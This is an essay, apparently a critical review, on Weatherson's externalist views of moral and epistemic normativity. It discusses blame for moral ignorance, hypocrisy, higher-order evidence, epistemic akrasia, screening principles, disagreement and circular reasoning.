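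The internalist won't want to say that the most important thing is for Antoine to follow his principles. Weatherson argues that appealing instead to the principles it is rational for him to hold doesn't solve her problem. If coherence is enough to make principles rational, Antoine meets the standard. If his evidence must actually support them, he fails only by a standard he doesn't accept, and she can no longer object that externalism fails to guide people. Telling Antoine to believe what his evidence really supports is no more help than telling Zania to do the right thing, because he thinks he is already following that advice.

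In chapter 4, Weatherson puts a further case to people who think we should treat moral ignorance like factual ignorance. Some people break both the correct principles and their own, while thinking they are living up to their own. Suppose the woman with four options had accepted Sepielli's rule but made an arithmetic mistake, so that B seemed best. Choosing B is wrong, since A is right, and it also breaks her own rule, which favours D. Her only defence is that she thought she was following that rule.

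Weatherson argues that there is nothing both plausible and positive to say about people who don't know what their own principles require. If he's right, their ignorance doesn't earn them the credit that internalists want to give for moral ignorance. Internalists then need a reason to treat moral ignorance like factual ignorance, since they don't treat every kind of ignorance alike.

Internalists might have a reason to treat moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty but not like mistakes in calculation. Johnson King thinks of moral uncertainty as uncertainty about what the world is like morally. On this view, it resembles factual uncertainty because both are about the person's situation, while a mistake in working out what one's rule implies is a different kind of failure. There may also be something good to say about the woman who got her sums wrong, since she did her best if she checked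 them twice.

Russell builds on this idea. He thinks Weatherson overlooks the standard of doing the best you can, which lies between following what you *think* the evidence supports and following what it *does* support. It isn't clear that Antoine did his best, since he may not have thought about the matter enough, and Robespierre ignored obvious evidence. So Russell can criticise both without requiring everyone to get the right answer.

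But suppose Antoine thinks about it for years, listens to every objection, and still concludes that the prankster should die. Russell can say that Antoine has done his best, in which case another fanatic passes the test. Or he can say that Antoine's best wasn't good enough, which brings back a standard Antoine doesn't accept. Russell's wording suggests the second answer, since he wants people to consider the evidence they *should* have as well as the evidence they do have. He also wonders whether "do the best you can" offers any more guidance than "do the right thing". The principle is more convincing as an account of when to blame people, which is his other use for it.

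### Do false moral views excuse?

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) uses facts about blame to argue that people should not hedge against moral risk. She holds that how people should act usually depends on their beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is true, not on their moral beliefs.

In one of Harman's examples, Bob has taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter Sue. A conservative speaker he has been listening to says that teaching women to drive is a grave wrong. The speaker doesn't dispute any of the facts, such as how well women drive, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that the speaker is mistaken. But if the wrong would be grave enough, a 10 per cent chance of committing it makes teaching Sue too risky for a hedger. Harman thinks Bob should teach her anyway, and that Sue could reasonably resent him if he didn't, even if she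 knew about his doubts.

Her main argument is about people who have no doubts. It runs roughly as follows:

1. If people should act on their moral credences, someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what it requires.
2. A person is blameworthy for an act only if, given everything she believed, she shouldn't have done it.
3. So if people should act on their moral credences, someone who does a terrible thing because she is certain of a false moral view is not blameworthy for it.
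4. But such people *are* blameworthy.
5. So it isn't true that people should act on their moral credences.

The fourth step is the controversial one. Harman defends it with the case of Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its business. She thinks he is as clear an example of a blameworthy person as one could find.

Harman argues that excusing some people who act on false beliefs doesn't give us a reason to excuse Max. We excuse Anne, who gives her sick husband poison that she has every reason to think is a cure. Her not knowing that she is poisoning anyone is enough to explain why she isn't to blame, so we don't have to add that people are also innocent whenever they fail to see that what they are doing is *wrong*. Max, unlike Anne, knows that he is killing innocent people.

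Harman rejects the view that Max is to blame only for his beliefs, on the grounds that he must have been careless in forming them. She thinks this view treats the killings too lightly. She also thinks it underestimates how hard ethics is, because Max may have thought about morality as much as most people do and decided that everyone else has fallen for a "wimpy" version of it. She holds that people are to blame when they act wrongly because they don't care enough about what matters morally, such as other people's lives. Max's belief and his killings both show this lack of concern, so she blames him for both, even if testimony from people he trusted gave him good reason for his belief.

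Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, replies that hedgers can avoid implausible conclusions about blame. Harman had said that they could do so only by making their view uninteresting, like an account of what we should believe about the age of the earth if we ignored the scientists and listened only to Tom. Sepielli answers that a rule for hedging specifies a person's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. Zania would certainly like to know that. But a person's best try needn't excuse her. Killing for the family may well be Max's best try, given what he is certain of, and that doesn't make it much easier to forgive him. If so, a rule can be useful to someone in doubt without determining whom we should blame, and Harman's argument is a weaker objection to hedging than she thinks.

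### Bonnie and the limits of blame

Gideon Rosen is the main opponent of Harman's view of blame. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, separates whether an act was wrong from whether the person is to blame for it. A kleptomaniac who steals a candy bar acts wrongly, but we may decide not to hold it against her. On Rosen's view, as Harman (2011) summarises it in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, you are blameless if you don't believe your act is wrong and you haven't mismanaged your beliefs. Max would therefore be blameless if he managed his beliefs carefully enough.

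In chapter 5, Weatherson discusses Rosen's example of Bonnie, whom a virus has left unable to see that other people's interests give her any reason to act. She takes a cab from a family that has been waiting a long time in the rain. Weatherson seems to think she is not blameless. Russell disagrees. He asks us to imagine that Bonnie sees other people's interests the way most of us see the rule against eating peas with a spoon, and he thinks this is enough to excuse her.

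Russell is probably right about Bonnie. She certainly doesn't care enough about the family in the rain, but Harman's account seems too harsh in blaming her for it. Much of her excuse, though, comes from the virus, which has destroyed her ability to respond to other people's needs. That is more like an illness than a mistaken opinion. Max has that ability and has reached the wrong conclusion, so one can excuse Bonnie without excusing him.

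Russell also has less exotic examples. He thinks people who ate meat not so many years ago were blameless, even if eating it was wrong, and that Huckleberry Finn would have been blameless if he had honestly weighed what his elders taught him against what he knew of Jim and then turned Jim in. Weatherson holds that anyone who acts wrongly is to some extent blameworthy, which is false if Russell is right about even one of these cases. Externalism would then not be true of blame, though it could still be true of right and wrong, a possibility Russell leaves open.

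Weatherson had already given a partial answer in 2014. Even philosophers who think moral ignorance can excuse people, such as Susan Wolf and Cheshire Calhoun, think it does so only in special circumstances, and the wrongdoer may be unable to tell whether she is in them. Rosen's condition is similar, because a person can mismanage her beliefs while thinking she has been careful. So the rules for excusing people are also standards that people may not know they have failed to meet. But these standards concern how someone came to her moral views, and Weatherson usually wants to leave such standards out.

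### Hypocrisy

If living up to your own principles doesn't matter in itself, it is hard to see what is wrong with hypocrisy. In the 2014 article, Weatherson still thought hypocrisy was a fault, and he attributed it to a man who eats meat while nearly sure that doing so is wrong.

But this would make Huckleberry Finn a hypocrite too. Weatherson replied that Huck goes against his principles for Jim's freedom, whereas the meat-eater does so for a tastier lunch. He argued that giving up on morality for something so trivial and selfish shows a bad character and is a sign that worse will follow. He also denied that this made Martha a hypocrite for ordering steak, since she believes eating meat is permissible and merely has doubts.

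He even had an externalist account of hypocrisy. Someone's beliefs and values might favour one act while she thinks they favour another. On this account, if she does what she thinks they favour, she is a hypocrite without knowing it. This avoids the regress, but "hypocrite" is an odd word for a person who is sincerely trying to do what she thinks best.

By the time he wrote the book, Weatherson had decided that there is nothing wrong with hypocrisy as such. He argues in chapter 6 that whenever a hypocritical act seems wrong, something else about it explains why. This position fits his general view better, and he had already made most of the argument for it. The meat-eater's fault was his willingness to do something he thought seriously wrong for the sake of lunch, and Huck's case shows that a person can break their principles without any such fault.

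Russell suggests that hypocrisy might be a vice only in people whose principles are good. He compares it to breaking a promise. A promise to do something horrendous may create no duty, but it doesn't follow that promises never do. Similarly, we can wish Robespierre had been more of a hypocrite and still think it bad when people betray good principles.

But when decent people betray good principles, they usually also do something bad, and Weatherson can say that the bad act is all that is wrong. A fairer test would compare two people who evade the same amount of tax. One believes evasion is wrong because it cheats others, and the other has never seen a problem with it. For Russell to be right, the first must be worse. But on Harman's account the first has something in her favour, because believing for the right reasons that an act is wrong is already a way of caring about what matters.

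## How does the same thesis apply to belief?

In the second half of the book, Weatherson argues that it is not wrong in itself for someone to believe something she thinks she shouldn't, just as it is not wrong in itself for a hypocrite to act against her own principles. On his view, a believer should weigh her evidence by the correct rules, whether or not she thinks she is doing so.

His opponents link the two with what he calls a level-crossing principle. A simple one, which Whiting states in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence*, is that it is irrational to believe something while believing that it's irrational for you to believe it.

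### Change Evidentialism

Weatherson replaces all such principles with Change Evidentialism, which lets a person keep a rational attitude to a claim until her evidence for or against it changes. (If her attitude was irrational to begin with, the principle gives it no protection.)

An example of Whiting's shows why the two conflict. A detective has clues that support the butler's innocence, and she rationally believes that he is innocent. Her assistant then tells her that this belief is irrational. He is wrong, but she has good reason to trust him. Suppose also that his remark is no evidence of the butler's guilt, because he thinks it would be just as irrational to believe the butler guilty. Then:

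1. The clues make it rational for the detective to believe that the butler is innocent.
2. The remark is not evidence for or against his innocence, so by Change Evidentialism she may go on believing it.
3. The remark is good evidence that her belief is irrational, so she may rationally believe that too.
4. So she may rationally hold both beliefs.
5. But according to the level-crossing principle, nobody can rationally hold both.

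Weatherson rejects step 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* calls people who do this "level-splitters", because they let her base her belief about the butler on the clues and her belief about her own rationality on the assistant's remark.

Some philosophers instead deny step 3, because they think anyone can work out what rationality requires just by thinking, and so always has an answer to misleading testimony about it. As Whiting says, it's doubtful that fallible people can always do this. More philosophers deny step 2. They treat the remark as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether her belief is rational or her reasoning reliable. On their view, she may have to change her mind about the butler because of the remark, even though it has nothing to do with him.

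### Milica and the drug

Weatherson admits that a single counterexample would refute Change Evidentialism, and his book contains a good candidate. Milica has known Danail for years and has every reason to trust him. He tells her he saw a friend of theirs at the mall, and she believes him. Then she learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony.

Weatherson thinks she need not become any less confident that the friend was at the mall, although it seems obvious that she should. DeBenedetto and Peruzzi (2026) still include a drug case among the standard examples of higher-order evidence defeating a belief.

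Russell argues that you can lose a justified belief by getting evidence that it's false, such as a photograph of the friend at home, or by learning that your reason for it was no good, for instance that Danail was lying. He thinks the drug has no bearing on where the friend was and doesn't make Danail any less reliable, so Milica still has a perfectly good reason to believe him.

Russell replies that the drug nonetheless works just like news that Danail is a liar, because both give Milica reason to distrust the belief she ends up with. A lie would give her bad information to reason from, while the drug would make her conclusions unreliable even though her information is good.

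*Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* contrasts doubts about reasoning with ordinary doubts about a source. In an ordinary case, suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that the wall next door is red. You go in, it looks red, and your confidence rises sharply. Then you learn that your colour vision does no better than chance, and your confidence falls back to 50 per cent. Both changes follow from what you already believed about how a wall's appearance depends on its colour and your eyesight.

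Milica can't get the same result so easily. Before she took the drug, she would have said that if Danail reported seeing their friend, the friend was probably there. She would have said the same even assuming she was drugged, because the drug doesn't affect where the friend is or whether Danail is honest. So if she simply updates on everything she learns, her confidence doesn't change. To lower it, she has to stop relying directly on what Danail said and treat her own conclusion like a reading from a faulty instrument.

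Russell still has the more plausible verdict. If the drug had muddled Milica, she might well feel just as clear-headed as she does now, so she can hardly ignore the drug just because her reasoning seems fine. But Russell has to explain how she loses a reason that she is still aware of.

*Do Judgments Screen Evidence?* (Weatherson 2009) took an intermediate position, on which doubts about whether your evidence supports a claim are *sometimes* a reason to be less confident in it. He distinguished ordinary methods from basic ones, which you can use without first having reason to think them sound. You shouldn't trust a kitchen scale if you have no idea whether it works, but you can make simple logical inferences without first proving that logic is reliable. Even a basic inference can be defeated, though a weak doubt may not be enough. On this view, the verdict on Milica would depend on whether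 trusting testimony is basic and on how strong her evidence about the drug is. Change Evidentialism, by contrast, never requires her to change her mind because of a doubt about her reasoning alone.

A level-splitter can soften the verdict by criticising Milica instead of her belief. In chapter 7, Weatherson distinguishes whether a belief is rational from whether the believer is wise. The philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, another level-splitter, makes a similar suggestion about pilots who ignore a warning that thin air may be impairing their judgment. Ignoring such warnings is a bad habit, even when the pilot's calculation is right. The distinction explains much of the intuition that Milica should be less confident, since people who share it may be judging only her wisdom and not whether her belief is rational.

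Bradley (2025), in *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, goes further and argues that words like "ought" refer to different things in different contexts, so the true answer to the question depends on the context. If that is true, Weatherson and Russell could both be right.

### When self-doubt should make you bolder

In chapter 8, Weatherson complains that philosophers have considered too few cases, concentrating on people who learn that they may be overconfident. But if evidence about your reasoning can require you to lower your confidence, such evidence should sometimes require you to raise it, and he thinks the results in those cases are implausible.

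In an example from the 2009 article, a doctor named Helen has been on duty for 12 hours and knows that doctors at that stage of a shift are usually too cautious. She is immune to this, but has no reason to think so. She concludes that her patient should probably get 100 micrograms of a certain drug, although it would harm him on some realistic explanations of his symptoms. Further tests would settle the matter, and she would order them if she had just come on duty.

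The view Weatherson is attacking implies that Helen should conclude that she is probably being too cautious, become more confident in her diagnosis, and prescribe the drug. He calls this "a horrible breach of good medical practice".

He compares her with a resident in an example by David Christensen, a leading defender of higher-order evidence. The resident learns that he has been awake for 36 hours and loses confidence in his prescription. Weatherson agrees that the resident should get someone to check it, but denies that he must doubt it. Doctors have a duty of care, so before giving a drug they may need to know that it's right and know that they know. The resident should be cautious if either the patient's symptoms or his own condition gives him reason to be.

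This is a sensible account of how doctors should act, but it weakens the argument about Helen. If she should wait whenever either kind of evidence gives cause for caution, she should order the tests even if it *is* rational for her to be more confident, because going from 80 to 85 per cent sure wouldn't justify risking the patient's life. A better example would remove that danger. Suppose Helen is only writing down her best estimate for a training exercise, and knows that tired doctors' estimates tend to be too low. It doesn't seem absurd for her to raise hers slightly.

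### Aki

If the detective holds both beliefs, she is epistemically akratic. In chapter 10, Weatherson defends such akrasia with the case of Aki, who has been persuaded by clever arguments that nobody should believe anything on the basis of testimony. A friend tells her that the Detroit Tigers won last night, and she believes it. The Tigers were playing a stronger team, so without the friend's report she should have thought they lost.

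Weatherson calls Aki "a paragon of rationality". She responds correctly to good evidence despite her bad theory, much as Huckleberry Finn does right while thinking it wrong. Since the arguments for her theory look sound to her, Weatherson thinks she should believe both that the Tigers won and that it is irrational for her to believe they did.

That conjunction sounds terrible. Richard Feldman had objected that beliefs of this kind can't be both true and reasonable, because if the second half is true, Aki's evidence doesn't support the first. Weatherson replied in 2009 that the second half is false. So Aki doesn't *know* the conjunction, but she can reasonably believe it, because people can reasonably believe false things and she has good evidence for each half.

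Weatherson also offers a moral parallel. Frances rightly believes that you may lie to stop someone doing something terrible, until some brilliant Kantian professors convince her otherwise. Then a man with an axe comes to her door looking for her flatmate. She should lie to him, but given what the experts have told her, she should also believe that lying is wrong. If what you should do can differ from what you should believe you should do, Weatherson suggests, the same may be true of belief.

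The parallel won't persuade a committed internalist, who already disagrees about Frances. Aki is the better example, because following her theory would mean ignoring her friend and concluding that the Tigers lost. But akrasia looks worse when people act on it. In Whiting's version, the detective decides to release the butler because he is innocent, and asks her colleagues to stop her because it's irrational to believe he is innocent.

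Weatherson's more general argument depends on Timothy Williamson's claim that our evidence isn't "luminous", meaning that we aren't always in a position to know what it is. In Bradley's example, someone who only just feels cold may believe that she feels cold but not know it, because if she had felt slightly warmer, she would have believed the same thing and been wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a case in which this leads to akrasia. Chloe glances at a clock that has a minute hand but no markings. The hand points to 20 minutes past, but she can't see its position exactly. Say that wherever the hand points, it's rational to have credence 0.6 in that minute and 0.2 in each of its neighbours (the figures are invented). Chloe should then have credence 0.6 that it points to 20. But she also knows that if it points to 19 or 21, her credence in 20 ought to be only 0.2. So her best estimate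 of how confident she should be is:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44

On Weatherson's view, a person sometimes should be more confident than she thinks she should be. He argues that every form of akrasia his view allows is plausible once we accept that evidence isn't luminous, and that the arguments against akrasia support the claim that evidence is luminous just as well, or as badly.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks akrasia is always irrational. It is a weaker defence of Aki, because Chloe doesn't know exactly what her evidence is, whereas Aki knows what her friend said and has a false theory about what it supports. Several philosophers allow akrasia in cases like Chloe's, where one can predict that what is rational to believe won't match the truth, but still condemn it elsewhere. Skipper, in *Does Rationality Demand Higher-Order Certainty?*, instead argues that rational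 people must always be certain what they should believe, because uncertainty about it leads to a mild form of akrasia.

In a 2026 article, Bradley accepts Williamson's argument but denies that it refutes internalism. He argues that although no single rule about our inner states can always guide us, there may still be some rule that can guide us at any given time. For example, a person who can't tell whether she is cold may still know that she isn't hot, and follow a rule about that.

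But Weatherson denies a different kind of internalism. Bradley even argues that people can be guided by rules they don't explicitly know, with Huckleberry Finn as his example, and Weatherson could agree with that.

### Judgments Screen Evidence

The principle Weatherson calls Judgments Screen Evidence, or JSE, would explain how Milica loses her reason to believe Danail. "Screening" is easiest to see with fingerprints. A suspect's prints at a crime scene are evidence that she is guilty, because they show that she was there. Once the police know that she was there, the prints add nothing. In terms of probability, her presence screens off the prints because

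Pr(guilty, given presence and prints) = Pr(guilty, given presence).

According to JSE, a judgment screens off the evidence it is based on. Once Milica has judged that the friend was at the mall, her evidence is the fact that she made that judgment, and Danail's report adds nothing. If she then learns that her judgments about testimony are unreliable, she has nothing left to support her belief.

JSE has some appeal. If a sensible person concludes something, her conclusion gives others a reason to believe it, so perhaps it gives her one too. But she would be counting the same evidence twice if she added her conclusion to the evidence that led her to it. Under JSE she avoids this by counting only the conclusion.

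But JSE makes people disregard too much evidence. Suppose you are usually wrong about directions. Nine experts tell you to turn left, and you conclude that you should. Your agreement is a small reason to doubt them, but surely the word of nine experts outweighs it. According to JSE, once you have reached your conclusion, you can no longer appeal to what the experts said, only to your own poor judgment.

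Weatherson's main objection is that a regress follows if a judgment replaces the evidence behind it. A second judgment, made in light of the first, should then replace the first, a third should replace the second, and so on, until no evidence is left.

He illustrates the problem with a forecaster who is a good judge of baseball but slightly overconfident, and knows it. When her credence that a team will win is *x*, the rational credence is

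*y* = *x* + sin(2π*x*)/50.

If she starts at 0.75, the formula gives 0.73. But 0.73 is now her judgment, and if it needs the same correction, she must lower it to 0.71, then 0.69, and so on towards 0.5. She ends up treating the game as a toss-up, although she knows that the home team is much stronger and that stronger teams usually win.

One way to stop this is to say that a rational person makes only judgments that need no correction. Here she could then use only the probabilities 0, 0.5 and 1, so she could never think a team likely to win without being certain of it. Russell reports an even sillier result from the book, in which a team must win more games than it plays. This could happen if a forecaster knows that she always guesses ten wins too few and keeps adding ten to each corrected guess, because her estimate would soon exceed the number of games in the season.

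Weatherson asks what could justify the obvious reply, that she should correct her forecast once and stop. Suppose someone can see two apples and two oranges in a basket. She has made mistakes with simple sums before, but she greatly overestimates how often. Correcting for her mistakes should make her less sure that there are four pieces of fruit, and then correcting for her excessive self-doubt should make her fairly sure again. Weatherson thinks she should just believe that there are four.

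The forecaster has a good reason to stop after one correction if she has kept records and the teams she puts at 0.73 after correction do win 73 per cent of the time. But few people have such records, and JSE gives people without them no reason to stop.

Weatherson accepts the reverse principle, that the reasons for a judgment screen off the judgment. Danail's report is Milica's evidence, and the fact that she believed him adds nothing to it. Her judgment can still be evidence for a stranger who never heard what Danail said. The principle also avoids double counting, and it doesn't start a regress because nothing ever replaces the original evidence.

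Russell objects that internalists don't need JSE, the claim that every judgment replaces the evidence it is based on. They can say instead that *some* warnings about a person's reasoning defeat her beliefs. *Dispossessing Defeat* develops one version of this view, in which self-doubt takes reasons out of a person's possession, so she can be cautious and still respond properly to the reasons she has left.

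So refuting JSE doesn't settle what Milica should do. But the narrower view also faces a regress. If someone told her about the drug, her belief that she took it also depends on testimony, so the warning casts doubt on itself. Lasonen-Aarnio argues more generally that if a warning can defeat any rule of reasoning, it can also defeat the rule for responding to warnings. There must eventually be a rule that no warning defeats, which raises the question of why it couldn't have been the one Milica was following at the start.

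### Disagreement

Many philosophers think that when two equally competent people disagree, each should move toward the other's view. In an example Weatherson adapts from Christensen, two friends split a restaurant bill and add a 20 per cent tip. One works out that they owe $42 each and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in the past, so Christensen thinks each should regard the two answers as about equally likely.

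Weatherson points out that if the bill was $70, each friend owes $35 plus $7, or $42. The one who got $42 has evidence that entails her answer, and her friend's mistake doesn't change that. Even if the two answers get equal weight and cancel out, the bill still supports $42.

Pooling the evidence, as Weatherson recommends in chapter 12, can give a very different result from averaging the verdicts. Suppose that Ankita and Bojan, two brilliant detectives in the book, each start with credence 0.5 that a suspect is guilty, then find independent clues that put Ankita at 0.8 and Bojan at 0.7. (These figures are invented too.) Averaging gives 0.75. But Ankita's clues favour guilt by 4 to 1 and Bojan's by 7 to 3, so together they favour it by 28 to 3. Both detectives should therefore raise their credence to about 0.90, which is higher than either reached alone.

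If they had both been looking at the same clues, pooling their evidence would add nothing, and at least one of them might have misread the clues. So each should ask why the other holds her view. Russell, who rejects most of Weatherson's epistemology, basically agrees with him here.

The difficult cases are those in which people know they have exactly the same evidence, which Weatherson thinks is rare. The friends at the restaurant can both see the bill. Under pooling, they should believe whatever the bill supports, which is $42, but that's little help to the friend who is convinced that it supports $45. This friend has the same problem as Zania, but about arithmetic.

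Defenders of averaging have trouble saying which disagreements it should cover. Adam Elga thinks people should partly defer to their equals on ordinary questions but not on the question of how to respond to disagreement. Weatherson thinks the reverse. Someone who can see four pieces of fruit has every reason to keep believing there are four when her equal says there are five, but philosophers who disagree about how she should respond ought to be modest about their own views.

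### Circular reasoning

If Aki can learn from testimony without first having reason to trust it, other people can presumably use other methods in the same way, and this seems to allow some very bad reasoning. A pilot looks at her fuel gauge and believes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the gauge was right. After twenty flights she has a perfect record for the gauge, though she has never checked it against anything else. Philosophers call this the problem of easy knowledge.

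In chapter 9, Weatherson has no single answer to circular reasoning and has to take its kinds one at a time. The distinction he drew in 2009 suggests how he could treat some of them. A fuel gauge is like a kitchen scale, so the pilot needs some reason to trust it before she relies on it. She can't demand a reason to trust every method, because she would have to use some method of reasoning to find that reason.

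Sophie Horowitz has a version that is harder for level-splitters. This time the pilot is using her own calculations, and she has been warned that the altitude may be affecting her mind. If she may keep each conclusion despite the warning, it seems that she can tally her conclusions, note that she was right every time, and dismiss the warning. It would be absurd to dismiss it that way. The best reply may be that a test is worthless if what you are testing couldn't have failed it. The pilot compared her conclusions only with themselves, so she was bound to get a perfect record whether or not she could think straight.
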